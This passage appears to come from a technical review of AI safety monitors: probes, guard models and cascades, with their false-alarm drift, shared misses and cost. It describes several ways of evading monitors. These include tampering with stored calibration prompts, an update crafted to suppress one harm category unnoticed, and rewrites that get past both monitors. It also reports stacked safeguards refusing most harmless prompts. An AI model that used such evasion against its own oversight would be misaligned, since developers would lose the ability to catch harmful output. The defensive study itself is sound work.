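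In both cases, the probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, but the scores had moved relative to the threshold. Shire and Kim found that changes in the average and spread of the harmless scores explained most of the effect. In the second part of the study, these two changes together reproduced the change in the false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 comparisons across layers, while the change in the average alone did so in 73.0%. A nonlinear probe had the same problem, and its false positive rate at least doubled in seven of the nine comparisons in the first part of the study.

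Training a model to be safer can raise a safety probe's false positive rate more than ordinary training does. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B v0.1 on general instructions and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. After 25 training steps, the false positive rate at the worst-affected layer was 1.6 times its target with the general data and 21 times with the safety data. They suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the probe's harmful side. They ran each kind of training only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

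Developers can correct the false positive rate without new labels by running a saved set of harmless prompts through the updated model and choosing a new threshold from the scores. In the first part of the study, this brought the average rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target, but it did not always restore detection. For the Mistral-7B update with the largest increase, detection at the corrected threshold was 35.1%, down from the original 39.6%.

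The stored prompts also need protection from tampering. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the ten highest scores determine the threshold. When Shire and Kim replaced ten harmless prompts with harmful ones that had very high scores, the threshold rose so high that the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

Checking a probe on harmless prompts cannot show whether it has become worse at detecting one kind of harm. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls the update and tries to lower the probe's scores for a single category. For one of three categories, the attack succeeded in three of five runs without triggering a check based on AUROC or one based on the estimated false positive rate. Testing the probe on a small set of labelled harmful prompts from each category detected all three cases. Shire and Kim designed this test after seeing the attack's results, and it works only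 for the categories it covers and only if the attacker does not know the prompts.

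## Combining probes with other monitors

Adding a second monitor to a probe helps only if it catches attacks that the probe misses. A guard model seems well suited to this because it reads the text instead of the activations, but both can miss the same attack, for example if a rewritten request looks harmless as text and also lowers the harm signal inside the model.

### The cost of shared misses

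Suppose two monitors check the same harmful inputs and miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of them. The share that both miss is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two monitors' misses. The first term is the joint miss rate for independent monitors, and the second corrects for overlap.

If a probe misses 30% of attacks and a guard model misses 20%, together they miss 6% if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, they miss $0.06+0.6\times0.183$, or about 17%. The guard model then misses 57% of the attacks that get past the probe, compared with 20% of all attacks. Adding the probe to the guard model lowers the miss rate by 3 percentage points, instead of the 14 points it would with independent errors.

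Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that correlations are hard to compare between pairs of monitors with different miss rates. In this example, the pair can miss at most the 20% of attacks that the guard model misses on its own, so the correlation can't exceed 0.76. The correlation also depends on which attacks are tested. An attacker can search for inputs that get past both monitors, so a correlation measured on a fixed set of attacks may be too low.

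### Either, both or a cascade

The system can raise an alarm if either monitor flags an input, or only if both do. It can also use a cascade, in which the probe checks every input and passes suspicious ones to the guard model for a decision.

The table continues the example. Each monitor flags 1% of harmless inputs, and their false alarms also have a correlation of 0.6. In the cascade, the probe has a lower threshold, so it passes 95% of attacks and 10% of harmless inputs to the next monitor. The ranges for the cascade run from independent errors to the greatest possible overlap.

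| Rule | Attacks missed | False alarms | Harmless inputs the guard model reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 30% | 1% | None |
| Guard model alone | 20% | 1% | 100% |
| Alarm if either flags | 17% | 1.4% | 99% |
| Alarm only if both flag | 33% | 0.6% | 1% |
| Cascade | 20–24% | 0.1–1% | 10% |

Flagging an input when either the probe or the guard model flags it misses the fewest attacks but raises the most false alarms, and the guard model must read every input the probe hasn't flagged. Requiring both monitors to flag the input takes little compute and raises few false alarms, but an attacker needs to evade only one of them. A cascade also requires both, but it sets a lower threshold for the probe, so more attacks reach the guard model and fewer are missed.

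Cunningham and colleagues express the cost of a cascade as

$$C=C_1+f\,C_2,$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the costs of the two stages and $f$ is the share of harmless inputs that reach the second. Harmful inputs are rare enough to ignore. If the probe costs 0.1% as much as the monitored model, the second stage costs as much as that model, and 5% of inputs reach it, the total is 5.1%. In their tests, the best cascades cut the cost of running the strongest classifier on everything by more than 90% without a significant loss in detection.

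The main weakness of a cascade is that the second stage never checks the prompts that the first stage clears. If the probe clears 5% of attacks, the cascade misses at least 5%, however good the guard model is. Cunningham and colleagues warn that an attacker may only need to make the weak first stage classify a prompt as safe with high confidence. Lowering the first stage's threshold helps only if attacks still score higher than most harmless inputs. In Llama-3.1-8B, PAIR's prompts score below harmless ones on the harmfulness direction, so a first stage that read only that direction would have to send most harmless traffic to the second stage to catch them.

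Cunningham and colleagues found that a cascade sometimes did slightly better than its strongest classifier alone. They attribute this to the two stages making different errors. Suppose a probe clears 90% of harmless inputs and passes the rest to a guard model whose errors are independent of the probe's. The guard model could then use a lower threshold, flagging 10% of the harmless inputs it reads, while the whole system flagged only 1%. At that threshold it would catch more attacks, possibly enough to make up for those the probe cleared.

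### Adding the scores together

A system can also average the two monitors' scores and compare the result with one threshold. This can catch an attack that scores moderately high on both monitors but not high enough for either to flag it alone.

Suppose each monitor's scores have a standard deviation of 1, and an attack raises the average score on both by 2. If the scores have a correlation of $r$, their average has a standard deviation of

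$$\sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}}.$$

If the scores follow a normal distribution, either monitor alone catches 37% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. Averaging their scores catches 60% if $r$ is 0.2, but only 41% if $r$ is 0.8. Averaging helps because independent errors partly cancel out, so it adds little when the monitors make the same errors.

### Anthropic's cascade

The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* combines a cascade with averaging. A linear probe checks every exchange as the model writes its answer. If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the final score is

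$$z=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

The probe therefore still influences the decision after it has passed the exchange on.

Anthropic ran the system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026, without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of traffic, so fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges sent to the classifier would have ended in a refusal. The probe raised too many false alarms to block conversations by itself.

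Anthropic also paid red-teamers to attack this system and three others. The table shows how much compute each system uses relative to the oldest. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons of mass destruction, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Production traffic refused |
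|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cascade with a probe costs about an eighth as much as the two-classifier cascade and about a fortieth as much as the single classifier. It also had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but the counts are too small to show that it is the most robust. If it were as vulnerable as the two-classifier cascade, red-teamers would have found 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, with a nearly 50% chance of finding one or none. The robustness comparison is also weaker because the systems protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the rewards and some of the questions between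 tests.

Two monitors can miss the same attack even when they read different text. In the oldest system, the input classifier read only the prompt and the output classifier read only the answer. Some attacks scattered a harmful request through harmless material and disguised the answer, so neither the prompt nor the answer looked dangerous on its own. A single classifier that read both together had about half as many vulnerabilities per attempt, although this comparison also relies on small counts.

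### Why Gemini's cascade can miss less than its language model

In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested for Gemini, the probe has two thresholds. The system treats an input as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if the score is above the upper one. Only inputs with scores in between go to a language model, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, for a decision.

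The upper threshold allows this cascade to miss fewer attacks than the language model does alone. If the language model misses a share $m$ of attacks, the cascade misses

$$m-a+b,$$

where $a$ is the share that the language model would miss but the probe flags outright, and $b$ is the share that the language model would catch but the probe clears. Suppose the language model misses 10 attacks out of 100. If the probe flags 4 of those outright and clears one attack that the language model would have caught, the cascade misses 7. In a cascade with only a lower threshold, $a$ is zero, so adding the probe can't reduce misses unless the second stage also changes its threshold. The cost of the upper threshold is that the language model can't correct the probe's most confident false alarms.

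Judging by the two monitors' error rates, $a$ could be substantial for some attacks. Flash missed 8.7% of known jailbreaks and Google's rolling attention probe missed 2.4%, so the probe must have caught at least 6.3% that Flash missed, although it may not have scored all of them above the upper threshold. The probe missed about twice as many narrative rewrites as Flash did, so the cascade needs to send many of those to Flash.

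Kramár and colleagues report that the cascade used Flash on less than 10% of inputs and had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Sending Flash more inputs than the best share increased the error, which suggests that the probe classified some inputs better than Flash did. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a worse second stage than Flash at every cost.

These results are weaker evidence about missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues write that the cascade misses fewer attacks than the language model alone, but the chart they cite shows a weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. This error could fall even if the cascade missed more attacks. The confidence intervals also overlap at most points on the chart. The figures make it plausible that the cascade misses fewer attacks, but they do not establish by how much.

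### Whether probes and guard models fail on different attacks

Anthropic's tests provide the best evidence that a probe can complement a text classifier. The tests compared pairs of monitors on recorded attacks, with every system set to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations. When the probe's scores were averaged with the Haiku classifier's, the combined system missed far fewer attacks than either monitor alone. Averaging two classifiers' scores helped only modestly. The Haiku classifier's scores also had a lower rank correlation with the probe's scores than with the other classifier's.

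The researchers chose the weights for each pair using the test attacks, which makes the results look slightly better than they should. This probably matters little for the probe paired with the Haiku classifier, because equal weights worked almost as well. A more important limitation is that all the attacks were recorded in advance and concerned weapons of mass destruction.

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) found much less benefit from combining monitors. He wrote indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests, keeping the intent of each request the same. Gemma-4-31B answered 340 of the indirect versions but only 12 of the blunt ones. It refused the blunt version of 344 requests but answered a softer version of the same request. A monitor adds the most protection on these softer versions, because the model doesn't refuse them.

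Karne tested four guard models, two probes and a version of Latent Guard. At a 1% false positive rate, the best guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153 of these 344 requests. The three monitors that read activations each missed between 259 and 270. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

When each monitor kept its own threshold of 1% false alarms, the best pair missed 108 requests but flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. At the same false-alarm rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116, so most of the second monitor's apparent benefit came from flagging more traffic. With total false alarms held at 1%, no pair did better than gpt-oss-safeguard under the either-one rule. Averaging the scores did better for one pair, which missed 133. All seven monitors combined missed 184, more than the best monitor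 missed alone.

The reason seems to be that both kinds of monitor treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. Softer wording lowered the harm signal inside Gemma and two of the guard models. Karne also shifted the activations of one of these guard models, Qwen3Guard, along the average difference between indirect and blunt requests, without changing the text. Qwen3Guard then flagged 100% of the indirect requests, up from 26%, while a random shift of the same size had almost no effect.

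Results from Mishra and colleagues also suggest that some probes mostly duplicate a text classifier, and so are likely to add little to one. At the last instruction token, Latent Guard did worse than a word-frequency classifier they trained on similar data. Linear and small neural-network probes only matched a classifier that used sentence embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a sentence's meaning. The harm signal failed on persuasion attacks and caught fewer harmful prompts than the model itself refused.

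Anthropic's probe may have added more because it also read the answer, which can be openly harmful even when the request looks harmless. Its training also focused on one kind of harm, while Karne's monitors covered a broad range. No test has varied these factors separately, so it is unclear which matters more.

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, provide evidence that guard models can complement each other against disguised attacks. They used five types of attack on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 to test guard models that check answers. Llama Guard alone reduced attack success by 67%, and WildGuard alone reduced it by 71%. Using both, and rejecting an answer if either guard flagged it, reduced it by 84%. Independent failures would have given a reduction of about 90%, so the guards tended to miss the same attacks, but each still caught many that the other missed. This comparison is rough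 because the figures average over attack types and count a harmful goal as achieved if any of several attempts succeeds.

Adding guards beyond the first two brought smaller gains. A third guard, which reduced attack success by only 16% on its own, raised the pair's reduction to 85%, and all four guards together reached 88%. Luo and Han also tested combinations of input and output guards on newer models. One reduced attack success by 92% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but it rejected 7–8% of harmless prompts that sounded alarming, while the undefended models rejected none. These tests did not include probes or hold the false-alarm rate constant, and the attackers did not adapt to the defences.

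Retraining a monitor to fix a shared weakness may work better than adding another monitor with the same weakness. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests at all three levels of bluntness. On new requests that Gemma answered when they were phrased indirectly, Qwen3Guard's detection rate rose from 24% to 89%, with about the same false positive rate on ordinary prompts. However, the retrained monitor flagged 9.4% of harmless prompts with alarming words, up from 0.4%. Karne did not retrain any probes.

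### Attacking a stack of seven safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether safeguards fail together when an attacker adapts to them. Their stack contained an 8-billion-parameter guard model, two linear probes, two filters for unusual text, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a safeguard that takes a majority vote on the responses to several altered versions of the prompt. They used 100 harmful requests and two older 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Llama 2, and repeated the attacks three times.

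They distinguish three measures of shared failure:

| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| Shared vulnerable requests | Can an attacker get the same harmful requests past each safeguard, using a different prompt for each? |
| Shared missed prompts | Do the safeguards miss the same prompts? |
| Success against the full stack | How often does an attacker who targets all the safeguards together succeed? |

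The joint-miss formula applies to the second measure because it assumes that both monitors receive the same input. The first measure can give a very different result. For example, two safeguards might each let through a prompt requesting the same phishing email, but each might block the prompt that gets past the other.

For the first measure, pairs without the guard model had correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 on Vicuna. These values are little evidence of a serious shared weakness, because none was clearly higher than the average correlation of 0.62 between two runs of the same attack on the undefended model. The highest correlation for any pair exceeded that average by only 0.026, far less than the variation between runs. Some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, and this accounted for about 71% of the average correlation between safeguards.

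Pairs that included the guard model had correlations of at most 0.11. The guard model blocked almost every attack in this test, which left too few misses to measure a correlation reliably, so these low values don't show that it complements the other monitors especially well.

The second measure ran every safeguard on the same 800 attack prompts. Four of the seven safeguards, including both probes, let nearly all of the prompts through to the model unchanged. Two of these four were perfectly correlated with each other because neither blocked anything at its chosen threshold, so the correlation does not show that they detected harm in the same way.

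A high block rate can be equally misleading. On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but almost the same attacks succeeded as with no safeguard, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. Karne found the same problem with ordinary requests, where monitors mostly caught what the model would refuse.

For the third measure, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the whole stack. Without the guard model, the stack on Vicuna let attackers get harmful answers to 57% of requests, compared with 65% for the best single safeguard of the six. When tested separately, all six safeguards failed on the same 47% of requests, so the separate tests underestimated how often attacks on the stack would succeed.

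Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards, but randomness in the attack could explain part of it. The undefended attack succeeded on 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62 between runs. From these figures, the joint-miss formula gives about a 67% chance that two runs both succeed on a request, even with no safeguards. The formula gives the same figure for the two probes together, but they let through 75% when attacked as a pair. Requiring success in several separate runs therefore lowers the prediction even if the safeguards do nothing, which makes it unreliable whatever role interactions play.

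The full stack let through 2%, but the guard model alone let through 3%, so the other six safeguards added little or nothing measurable. The stack also refused 83% of harmless prompts designed to resemble the harmful ones, compared with 8% for Vicuna alone. On another set of 400 harmless prompts that sound harmful, it refused 398.

When the safeguards were tested separately, only 60% of the matched harmless prompts triggered a refusal from at least one of them. A stack of monitors that only read the same input would have refused exactly that 60%. The extra refusals came from interactions involving the system prompt and the safeguard that alters prompts, because both change how the model responds. Developers who combine only probes and guard models would avoid these interactions, but each monitor's false alarms would still add to the total.

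The guard model's effectiveness also depended on the attack. It let through 3% of attacks that added framing text around the request, but 19% of attacks that rewrote the request. The rewriting attacks succeeded more often even though they used about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts. Without any safeguard, they succeeded on only 22% of requests, so the guard model did little to stop them. This comparison is approximate because the 19% and 22% come from separate attacks on the defended and undefended models.

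An adaptive attacker got past the middle-layer probe on Vicuna every time, so the stack's protection against the first attack family depended almost entirely on the guard model. The guard model was much weaker against the second family.

### How far these results apply to production systems

The 57% and 83% figures are weak evidence of how often current production systems fail. Vicuna has weak safety training, and the tests covered only single prompts, not long conversations or agents. The probes read one layer's activations on the prompt, while Anthropic's probe reads every layer as the model answers. Developers can also train production probes on far more data. Alfano and colleagues found that their probe kept improving as they increased its training data to a million labelled passages.

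The Llama 2 results show why this kind of test is difficult on better-protected models. The full stack stopped all 300 attacks, which is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 1%. But it also refused all 500 harmless prompts, and Llama 2 alone refused half of one set and 88% of the other. With so few successful attacks and so many refusals, Alotaibi and Ahmed could not tell whether the safeguards complemented each other. A useful test of a current model with strong safeguards would need far more attack attempts.

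Their warning about separate tests is more likely to apply. The joint-miss formula holds for any model, and errors that look independent on recorded attacks may overlap once attackers target the whole system. In Anthropic's red-teaming, people attacked the complete cascade, so the single high-risk vulnerability found in about 198,000 attempts is better evidence of robustness than any combination of separate detection rates, but only for the kinds of weapons the red-teaming covered. Google's results for its cascade come from fixed test sets, so they are weaker evidence about attackers who adapt to it.

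The guard model's performance changes greatly between attack families, which also matters for newer systems. A cascade can look strong because its second monitor handles the tested attacks well, while its probe contributes little except lower costs. Developers can check this by recording both monitors' scores on each attack family, along with whether the model would have answered. This requires running the second monitor on attacks that the probe cleared, which a deployed cascade never does.
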